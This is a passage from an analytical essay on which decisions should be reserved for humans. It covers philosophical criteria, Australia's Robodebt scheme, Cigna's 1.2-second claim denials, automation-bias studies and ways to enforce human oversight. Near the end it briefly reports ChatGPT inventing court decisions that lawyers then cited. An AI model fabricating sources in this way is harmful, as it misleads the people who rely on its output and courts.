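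| Court rulings in Italy | A judge must answer for the ruling | No | Yes |
| Predicting crime from a profile alone (EU) | People should be judged on what they have done | No | Yes, within a narrow definition |
| Social scoring (EU) | Unrelated conduct should not count against someone | Mostly no | Yes, within a narrow definition |
| Decisions by software alone (GDPR) | People should be able to put their case to a person | Partly | No: consent, a contract or a statute can lift it |
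| Closing a courier's account (EU) | Workers need someone who can correct a mistake | Partly | Yes, once it is in national law |
| Therapy in Illinois | Untested products may harm patients | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing medical care in California | Software errs, and insurers gain from refusals | Partly | Yes |
| Renewing prescriptions in Utah | Software may miss a danger | Yes | No |
| Driverless cars on Californian freeways | The cars drive into closed lanes | Yes | No |
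| Ranking people by age or sex in a crash (Germany) | Every life counts equally | No | Yes |

The law is a poor guide to which reasons are permanent. Illinois bans AI therapy regardless of its quality, mainly because of a danger that better products could remove. The argument that nobody deliberates about the victims of an autonomous weapon would still apply however much the weapons improved, but it has not produced a treaty. Politics explains much of this, because a state can easily restrict a profession it already licenses, while a few military powers can block a treaty.

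Several of the reasons that don't depend on performance also have little to do with machines. It would also be wrong for people to carry out mass surveillance or social scoring by hand, to rank accident victims by age, or to arrest a man for a burglary he might commit because of his address and debts. These are good reasons to ban such practices permanently, but they don't show that any decision should be reserved for humans.

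To support a no-go zone, a reason must still apply if the machine works perfectly, and must no longer apply if a person decides instead. Of the reasons in the table, only the argument from dignity about weapons and the demand that a judge answer for her ruling clearly meet both conditions. Both depend on the assumption that a human decision gives people something a machine's decision can't. It is hard to say what that is and which decisions require it.

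Listing whole fields as off limits doesn't help much. *AI Contextual Framework* (Xie, 2025) would stop AI from replacing people in psychotherapy and palliative care, on the grounds that this work needs emotional intelligence and moral judgement that AI cannot replicate. That is a claim about performance, so better AI could refute it. Other proposals use more general criteria, which can be tested on three ordinary decisions: whether to release a prisoner on parole, whether a bank should lend someone €10,000, and which patient an emergency department should treat first.

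### Should machines only describe?

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that people should not delegate evaluations to machines. In an earlier paper, *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), he distinguished evaluations from descriptions, using the example of software that labels images. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions, while "bad" is an evaluation. "Suspicious" is both, because it describes someone's behaviour and condemns it. Robbins would let the software report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person would have to decide whether that makes him suspicious.

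The 2025 paper gives four reasons:

- Nobody can measure how often a machine's evaluations are right.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires.
- Machines that evaluate could change our values. Police officers who work for years with software that flags "suspicious" people might come to distrust whoever it flags.
- We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot supply them.

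The first reason is close to Moor's point about fuzzy standards. It counts against parole boards as much as parole programs, so it supports choosing people over machines only when combined with the second reason. The fourth reason might stop applying as AI improves.

Robbins's criterion is too narrow for parole. It would forbid the output "suitable for release" but allow "15% chance of reoffending". A legislature could then order prisons to release everyone below 10% and hold everyone else, and the software's number would determine who goes free. Robbins would presumably want a person to draw the conclusion in each case, but his distinction does not explain why, because people already made the value judgement when they wrote the law.

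The same problem arises with the loan. The bank's software is not allowed to call an applicant "creditworthy", but it can report a 4% chance of default. The bank can then automatically refuse everyone above 3%, so the applicant gets the same letter as if the software had judged creditworthiness itself.

The criterion is too wide for triage. Software that marks a patient as "urgent" is evaluating, since the label implies that somebody should see her first. If the software may only show that she has a 12% chance of dying within the hour, a busy nurse has to work out what to do with such a number for each of 30 patients. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, suggested a narrower version that covers only evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as detaining or shooting someone. That would exempt film recommendations but not triage, where the consequences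 are just as serious.

### Recognition respect

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that the person affected by a decision is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve because they are human moral agents, whatever their merits. When a judge sentences a man to life in prison, this respect requires her to make the judgement her own, knowing what it means for his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, a machine can recommend the sentence but cannot take responsibility for it. It also lacks self-consciousness and emotions, and does not share human vulnerability. A sentence decided by a machine would therefore deny the man the respect he is owed, even if every expert agreed that the sentence was right.

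Susienka asks whether anybody took responsibility for a correct decision, whereas the worry about a responsibility gap concerns whom to blame when a decision goes wrong. Her criterion also rules out nominal review, because an official who only passes on a program's conclusion has not made it their own.

She also argues that delegation is bad for the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to sentence people under a harsh law must keep considering whether the law is right. Some American juries refused to convict people who had helped enslaved people escape, although the law was clear and software that applied it perfectly would have convicted them.

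The argument from recognition respect applies fairly well to parole, but it seems to matter much more for refusals than for releases. If software freed a prisoner immediately instead of making her wait three weeks for a hearing, she would be unlikely to complain that nobody had borne the moral weight of the decision. The argument therefore supports asymmetric delegation, in which software can grant parole but only a person can refuse it, better than it supports a rule that a person must decide every case.

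The loan probably falls outside the criterion. Susienka focuses on people with particular duties towards those they decide about, such as judges and doctors, and thinks the decisions that need protection are likely to concern liberty, health and relationships. But a family that is refused a loan can lose its home, which may hurt them more than a night in jail. If we extended the criterion to every decision with serious effects, loan officers would have to show a kind of respect that few show now.

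The criterion seems to require a triage nurse to decide, because she has a duty of care, but a patient with an unnoticed heart attack mainly needs somebody or something to notice it. Susienka sets aside decisions in which people have no time to take back control, as with driverless cars, and accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She leaves the exact boundary to public debate. She therefore identifies a real loss that lawmakers should weigh, but does not show that it always outweighs the benefits.

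She goes too far in claiming that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who tells a patient that an operation is risky knows this from what happened to other patients.

### The non-delegable core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) base their criterion on democratic authority. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, they argue that governments may never delegate a "non-delegable core" of decisions to algorithms. This core includes any decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say a person must take part in making these decisions, not just review them later.

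One argument for a permanent limit is that nobody can remove or punish software. Voters give authority to a parliament, which gives it to ministers and officials, and people can remove or punish anyone in this chain. This argument differs from Weizenbaum's view that computers lack compassion and wisdom, and it leaves open whether a machine might decide better than a person.

- *People write the rules that the software follows.* Engin and colleagues answer that decisions in the core arise in circumstances that the rules did not foresee, so writing the rules is not the same as making the decision.
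- *A second AI could check the first.* This only makes the chain longer, since the second system cannot answer for the decision either.
- *Software may be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge.* They accept this, but reply that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

Their account of ministers weakens the last reply. They say that a minister traditionally answered for every decision made under her authority, although she saw hardly any of them. If she could answer for a tired clerk's decision, it is not obvious why she could not answer for the decision of a program she had approved. The best reply is that parliament or a court could also question the clerk about the case. Such questioning matters a great deal when an official has used her judgement to keep someone in prison, but not much when she has added up a tax bill.

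Parole clearly belongs to the core. An ordinary bank loan does not, because a private bank isn't exercising the state's authority, though a student loan from a public agency might. Triage has irreversible consequences, so a public hospital's triage decisions seem to belong to the core, but the same software could perhaps make the same decisions in a private hospital. The state uses coercive power when it fines a driver for speeding, so a speed camera's decisions would belong to the core too.

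The criterion is too wide because any one of the four features is enough to meet it. It would work better if it covered only decisions in which the state does grave harm to someone and must rely on judgement that nobody can write down beforehand. It would then still cover parole and sentencing, but not the speed camera or most triage. Engin and colleagues leave the boundaries in particular fields for later work. They also accept that involving a person in every decision is not always the right remedy. When software moderates millions of online posts, they want an institution to monitor the overall pattern instead.

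### Was automation to blame for Robodebt?

Human decisions might have prevented some of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme, but perhaps not all of it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received by understating their income. Engin and colleagues cite it as a case in which the government gradually removed human review. The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, and it took a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

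The scheme's main calculation was simple. Australians on benefits reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office held annual figures. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each two-week period.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software averaged her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. It therefore calculated that the government had overpaid her. To prove otherwise, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

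The average did not show what she had earned in any particular fortnight, so the government had no lawful basis for the debt. A clerk or more accurate software would have done the same sum and reached the same wrong answer. In that sense, the fault lay in the rule, which people had chosen. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan was not consistent with the law. Tribunal members later ruled against debts calculated in this way, but the government kept using the method and did not appeal.

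But automation made the consequences much worse. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated scheme started about 20,000 a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. If a person had needed an hour to examine each case, a million cases would have occupied about 600 full-time staff for a year. The cost alone would probably have forced the government to pursue fewer people, and some staff might have refused to raise debts they thought were wrong.

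Robodebt is weak evidence that machines should never decide. A rule requiring a person to approve each debt would have slowed the scheme, but ministers could have hired enough people and told them to use the same averaged incomes. The scheme is better evidence for asymmetric delegation, because software that could only cancel debts or increase payments could not have done this damage. It is also a warning about fixed rules in general, since the law already did not allow the debts and officials raised them anyway.

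### The cost of an absolute limit

The case against absolute limits is clearest in triage. Suppose that mistakes by nurses cause 20 deaths a year in a region's emergency departments, and software would reduce this to 12. Banning the software would result in eight more deaths a year than allowing it, or 18 more if a later version would reduce the deaths to two. The harm from the ban grows as machines improve, while whatever patients gain from having a human decide stays about the same.

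Someone who supports the ban no matter how much harm it does has to say that 18 deaths a year are better than letting software choose the order in which doctors see patients, which is very hard to believe. A more moderate supporter could say that the ban should be lifted if it does enough harm, but that makes it a conditional limit with a very demanding condition.

The case for delegating a decision to machines is weaker where people disagree about what a better decision would be. Cox (2026) argues that human judges cannot give the kind of explanation that people demand of machines, so this demand is not a reason to prefer human judges. But Cox also argues that uncertainty about what is right weakens the case for machine judges. Nobody can count unjust sentences the way a hospital counts deaths.

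An absolute limit can also preserve human bias. If a court has treated an ethnic minority harshly for decades, a defendant from that minority will not find it very comforting to hear that only a human can properly respect him. Susienka concedes that such a defendant may prefer an AI judge, and would not necessarily deny him one. People can become less biased, but the defendant cannot wait for that to happen before his trial.

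Rules also outlast the reasons for them. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle, partly because the vehicles frightened horses. Parliament did not exempt light motor vehicles until 1896. The people a rule protects often defend it after its purpose has gone. Illinois therapists, for example, would have an interest in keeping the ban on AI therapy even if chatbots became better than most of them.

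### Why a fixed rule can still be wise

People can accept that some exceptions to a rule would be right and still oppose allowing any. Many people think that torturing a terrorist could be justified if it were the only way to find a bomb, yet support an absolute ban on torture. They expect that interrogators who could make exceptions would make far too many.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over 20 years companies offer a government 100 programs to replace its parole boards. Thirty are better than the boards, and each would prevent 10 serious injustices. The other 70 are worse, and each would cause 20. Officials test the programs and approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

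- The 27 good programs they approve prevent 27 × 10 = 270 injustices.
- The 14 bad programs they approve cause 14 × 20 = 280 injustices.

Banning all 100 would have been slightly better, even though most of the approved programs were improvements. If the officials had approved only 10% of the bad programs, those would have caused 140 injustices, and judging each program separately would have been clearly better than a ban. Whether a ban is better therefore depends on how well officials can tell good programs from bad ones, as well as on the programs themselves.

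There are reasons to expect them to do this badly. The company knows its product better than they do and wants them to approve it. The government saves money, and the prisoners harmed by a mistake have little political influence. Engin and colleagues also describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which overruling a system becomes harder to justify as it performs better, so people gradually stop trying. The board may also get worse at deciding cases, because members who rarely hear them lose practice. The program may therefore look much better than the board in its tenth year, even if it was no better in its first.

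But officials don't always give in to pressure. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, even though drug companies have a lot of money at stake, and hardly anyone thinks regulators should ban all new drugs instead. Trials measure what a drug does, and doctors report many of its side effects afterwards.

A permanent limit makes most sense where mistakes are hard to see, the people in charge gain from them, and the victims can't easily complain. Wrongly refusing parole meets all three conditions, since nobody finds out how the prisoner would have behaved outside, and officials avoid blame for any crime he might have committed. So does targeted killing, because the army usually controls the information about who died. Triage is different, because hospitals can compare death rates and gain nothing from treating the wrong patient first. A bank that refuses good customers loses their interest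 payments, so it has some reason to look for its mistakes, but less reason to look for them among groups that bring in little profit.

This argument is about consequences, and it would fail if everyone knew that a program was perfect. It can still justify a law without exceptions, so a legislature can pass an absolute limit for reasons that depend on performance without contradicting itself. California's rule on refusing care is a good example, because insurers profit from wrong refusals that patients would struggle to prove. The Illinois ban is harder to defend this way, because researchers can measure whether patients recover, and dissatisfied patients can stop using the app.

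A fixed rule also need not last forever. It prevents the officials who run a system from making exceptions, but a parliament can repeal it after an open debate. This partly answers the complaint that rules outlast their reasons, though repeal can take a long time, as it did with Britain's early restrictions on motor vehicles.

### Does the public object on principle?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School (2025) tried to separate objections that fade as AI improves from those that persist however capable it becomes. Their American participants gave 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 2,357 participants, which works out to ten ratings each and about 25 per occupation.

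Friis and Riley found that participants supported automating about 30% of occupations with today's AI, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a human worker. Between 94% and 96% approved of AI as a tool to help people work. Participants considered only about 12% of occupations off-limits on moral grounds, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

Most objections in this survey were not absolute. But 42% of occupations still lacked support when participants imagined a better and cheaper AI, and only 12% were off-limits on moral grounds. For the other 30% or so, participants may have worried about jobs, or may not have believed in the AI they were imagining. An occupation also includes many tasks, so someone who opposes replacing judges may not mind software that schedules hearings or even decides parking fines.

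Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about more specific uses. The participants were chosen to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each saw 12 uses from a list of 100, so each use received about 70 ratings. For each one, participants ticked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

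Letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons was rated the least acceptable of the 100 uses, with an average of 1.31. Of the participants who rated it, 94% called it risky, 64% said it reduced accountability, 62% called it unnatural and only 8% saw a benefit. Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. The strength of this link may partly reflect people ticking whatever justified a dislike they already had. In a stricter analysis that gave equal weight to people who accepted and rejected each use, the five qualities still predicted 46.6%.

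The study did not ask whether people would accept a perfect machine, but its statistical model allows a rough guess. For uses by organisations, going from nobody to everybody calling a use risky lowers its predicted rating by 1.64 points, and the same change for benefit raises it by 1.05. If nobody thought AI control of nuclear launches was risky and everyone saw a benefit, the rating would rise to about

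1.31 + (0.94 × 1.64) + (0.92 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8,

which is still just below the neutral point of 4. This suggests that some of the objection does not depend on performance. But the estimated effect of benefit was not statistically significant, and people who stopped seeing a danger might also stop calling the use unnatural.

People's objections also depend on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people viewed AI more favourably than humans as an enforcer of moral rules that others had already settled. Participants thought AI was less likely to have ulterior motives. That is a reasonable basis for preferring software to a corrupt inspector, but software without ulterior motives can still enforce an unlawful rule, as Robodebt's did.

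Public opinion surveys don't settle which limits are right. Many people once thought in vitro fertilisation was unnatural, and far fewer object to it now. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tended to accept more uses of it, although the correlation was modest (0.22) and people who already liked AI may have used it more. If experience does change people's minds, an objection that looks absolute in one survey may be gone in the next. Surveys of the general public also include few of the people with the most at stake, such as prisoners waiting for a parole hearing.

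Public opinion matters to a legislature because courts work badly if people don't accept their rulings, and voters are entitled to pay for human judges even if machines would be cheaper. But a majority can support unjust treatment of a minority, so public support for human judges isn't enough to justify using them to someone who loses years of freedom because a human made a worse decision than a machine would have.

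## How a limit can be enforced

A regulator can easily check that a person signed a decision, but not that she made it. An insurer or an army that wants a machine's speed can therefore technically comply with a limit by paying someone to approve whatever the machine produces.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

One of the best-documented examples is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023. Cigna keeps a list of tests and the diagnoses that justify each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software compares its test and diagnosis codes and pays if they match. If they don't, it sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors who work for the insurer, to sign the denial.

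According to internal records and former staff, these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of work. According to a later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, Cigna's targets allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance (a prior authorisation). At that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for about 60 full-time doctors.

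The speed affected which claims Cigna refused. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for a minor test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a doctor had needed to open each file, most of those refusals would have cost more than they saved. A duty to make a real decision can therefore protect patients simply by making refusals expensive.

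Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary, even though the test had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all claims. According to Cigna, nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment and the patient's doctor can resubmit the bill with a corrected code. The company also said that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the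 savings go to clients such as employers.

Some of this is persuasive, since many of the refusals may have been right and a wrong one usually cost a patient a few hundred dollars at most. But the statement does not explain what a doctor contributed in 1.2 seconds. That is too little time to exercise medical judgement, and Cigna didn't need a doctor if comparing two codes was enough.

Cigna also said that the process involves no algorithms or AI, and it denied in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The label would matter under a law that applied only to AI, but it matters less under the older California provision that Cigna's patients invoked. That provision requires a competent health professional to make the refusal, whatever technology the insurer uses.

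On Cigna's own figures, PxDx is a case of asymmetric delegation, which protects patients only if the doctor's part is real.

### What the patients had to prove

Several patients sued Cigna in 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna had behaved as they said. He reasoned that if it had, the software rather than a doctor had denied the claims, because nobody can oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request. As in the European ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores, a signature was not enough to establish who had made the decision.

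The rest of the order shows how hard nominal review is to prove. Three of the six patients lost their challenge to the process because a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' records contained none, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth patient had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he said he didn't learn what that meant until he read ProPublica's article, five years after the denial. Insurers in other lawsuits have also denied that an algorithm handled the claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

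The court can order an insurer that loses to change how it handles all such claims, but the order would come late. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and witnesses were still giving evidence. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

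### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Researchers had warned about this kind of rule before the Cigna case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

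Green thought all three approaches failed. An agency could escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign them, although courts in Europe have since made this harder. Officials with real discretion often used it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also mentioned a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. The policies that required meaningful oversight called for reviewers who could disagree with the software, understood it and weighed all the relevant information, but none defined this precisely enough to test.

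His other complaint was that a promise of human oversight makes poor software look acceptable. He proposed that before adopting a system, agencies publish evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. They could use the system only after public review and approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which, unlike a welfare claimant, can run a trial. But the agency would be making the case for software it already wanted to buy, so somebody independent would have to check the trial.

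### Do people correct the machine?

Most of Green's evidence concerned older tools. Newer experiments confirm that automation bias exists, but its size varies a great deal.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but an organisation that buys such software may well prefer enthusiastic reviewers.

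*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test of 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials. A group of 702 members of the public of similar age and education did so in 9.0%.

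The cadets' training may explain some of this gap. But they were also better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

Expertise did not protect radiologists nearly as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. A product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long, but radiologists who see fewer errors may also be less prepared for them.

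Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the clearest cases of automation bias came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, though this doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

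The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Organisations control the interface and users' accountability, so they can reduce the bias or make it worse.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors never looked at the patient's file, unlike the radiologists, who looked at each image and let a suggestion mislead them. If so, automation bias also can't explain what happened at Cigna, and better training would have made no difference.

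### When review adds mistakes

Even a reviewer who tries hard can make the results worse. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of those errors, which leaves 35. But she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 new errors on average. The total rises from 50 to 63.5.

More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

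*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the AI errs in 5% of cases, review improves accuracy only when *c*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is more than 19 times *f*, the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Her *c* is only 10 times her *f*. She would have to catch more than 57% of the errors, or wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions. If the AI improves until it errs in only 1% of cases, *c* has to be more than 99 times *f*. Review therefore gets harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as the AI improves, even if the reviewer stays just as good.

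Wrongly overriding a machine can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If each AI error does more than about twice as much harm as each of the reviewer's, her work is still worthwhile. The calculation also assumes she sees every case. Suppose the software can pick out 100 doubtful cases that contain 40 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 12 errors and adds about two, so the total falls to roughly 40.

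Where neither of these applies, human review needs either better reviewers or a justification other than accuracy. One such justification is that a prisoner is owed a decision from someone who has considered her case and will answer for it. A legislature that accepts this may reasonably tolerate some extra errors, though it should admit this. But nominal review doesn't give the prisoner such a decision either, so anyone who defends human review on these grounds has to pay for the hours reviewers need.

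### The moral crumple zone

Nominal review can also be unfair to the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she wrote that such a person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

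In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive into an object. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for not supervising its drivers properly. A company that relies on people to stay alert for hours and does nothing to help them has contributed to the result.

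The reviewer's blame should depend on how much control she had. If a doctor chose not to open the file, she deserves some of the blame. If her employer's targets left her no time to open it, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the targets. A law that punishes only the person who signs gives the employer little reason to change them.

### Who finds out, and what follows

Governments and courts have several ways to enforce a limit.

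| Means | Who detects a breach | From what evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A medical board or insurance regulator, usually after a complaint | Patient files and signing records | Suspension or loss of the right to practise or sell insurance |
| Invalidity | The person affected, then a court | The stated reasons, the file and questioning of whoever signed | The decision has no effect |
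| Fines | A regulator | Company records, inspections and whistleblowers | A payment to the state |
| Liability | An injured person and her lawyer | Internal documents that the company must hand over | Compensation, or an order to change the process |
| Discipline of lawyers and doctors | Judges and opponents for lawyers, patients and colleagues for doctors | Court filings or medical records | A reprimand, removal from a case or suspension |
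| Procurement terms | The agency that bought the system | Audits, tests and usage logs | Withheld payment or cancellation of the contract |
| Treaty inspection | International inspectors or other governments | Site visits, samples and wreckage | Loss of voting rights or economic sanctions |

Courts have disciplined lawyers fairly quickly for citing cases invented by AI. In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a client against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and when the judge demanded copies, the two lawyers supplied invented texts. He fined them and their firm $5,000. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't deterring people. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers for invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can suspend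 a lawyer's licence.

False citations are easy to detect because the opposing side gains from finding them, and anyone with a legal database can check one in a minute. It is also clear whom to punish, because under federal rules a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made reasonable inquiries. Even so, researchers had counted hundreds of such cases worldwide by the end of 2025, so the high risk of being caught has not stopped careless lawyers.

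These sanctions also catch only lawyers whose AI made things up. If the AI's brief is accurate, nobody will notice that the lawyer never read it. California's new ban on handing core legal work to AI will therefore be much harder to enforce than the duty not to cite nonexistent cases.

Unlike the airline's lawyers, an insurer's patients see only a denial letter, and the evidence about who decided is on the insurer's computers. A medical board could in principle discipline a doctor who signs denials without reading the files. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court confirmed that the state's board could review an insurance medical director's refusal to approve an operation. But the board had only sent him a letter of concern, and it had acted because a surgeon complained. The threat of losing a licence is serious for a doctor, but it has little effect if no complaint reaches the board.

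Invalidity helps the victim directly, and its effects can spread quickly once somebody exposes a general practice. In 2010 a homeowner's lawyer questioned an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, who admitted under oath that he signed about 10,000 repossession documents a month without checking them. Several large lenders then suspended repossessions, and in 2012 five of them agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses. No AI was involved, but the fault was the same as in the Cigna case. Invalidity doesn't help when the harm can't be undone, as when the decision was to fire a missile.

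Fines have to be large because regulators miss most breaches. Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year by refusing to cover one nerve test without opening the files. If an insurer saving that much had a 5% chance each year of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $48 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fines are large enough, but California's $500 penalty for employers isn't.

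A lawsuit can expose internal documents that patients would never otherwise see, and a court order to change the process deals with the real problem. But few people will spend years in court over $350, which is why the Cigna case is a proposed class action. Liability also works best when it falls on the organisation that designed the review rather than on the doctors who carry it out, because only the organisation can hire more doctors.

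Before a public agency buys a system, it can write conditions into the contract, such as logs, a right to audit them and a trial of the planned human review, much as Green proposed. It can even require that the software have no function for rejecting anyone, as in Nowak's system for humanitarian aid. These terms are easy to check, but an agency that bought the software to save staff time has little reason to look for breaches, and an outside auditor would have more. The supplier is even less able to detect them. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

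Treaty inspection is the weakest of these ways to enforce limits on delegation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can take samples from soil or munitions, and in 2021 member states suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Limits on delegation are harder to check because an autonomous drone may be physically identical to one that waits for a person's approval, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Inspectors would need the code and mission logs to find a breach, and armies guard both closely. The convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons has no inspectors. A ban on weapons designed to target people would be somewhat easier to check than a requirement for human control, because target profiles and training data might survive as evidence.

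### Signs of a real decision

Suppose an inspector visits a welfare office where software recommends decisions and officials sign them. She can't see what the officials are thinking, but she can check four things.

- *Time per case.* The computer can record how long each official spends before signing. An average of 1.2 seconds rules out a real review of a medical file. A long time proves less, because the official may have left the file open while making coffee, and a minimum time would encourage exactly that. A short time isn't always damning either, since the West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice after looking at an aircraft for no more than ten seconds. Research on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The times themselves may also be in dispute. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers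 had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong.
- *Access to the file.* The logs can also show whether the official opened the claimant's documents or only the software's summary. But opening a document is not reading it. The file may also repeat the software's mistake, so the inspector should ask whether the official can telephone the claimant or request new evidence, and how often anyone does.
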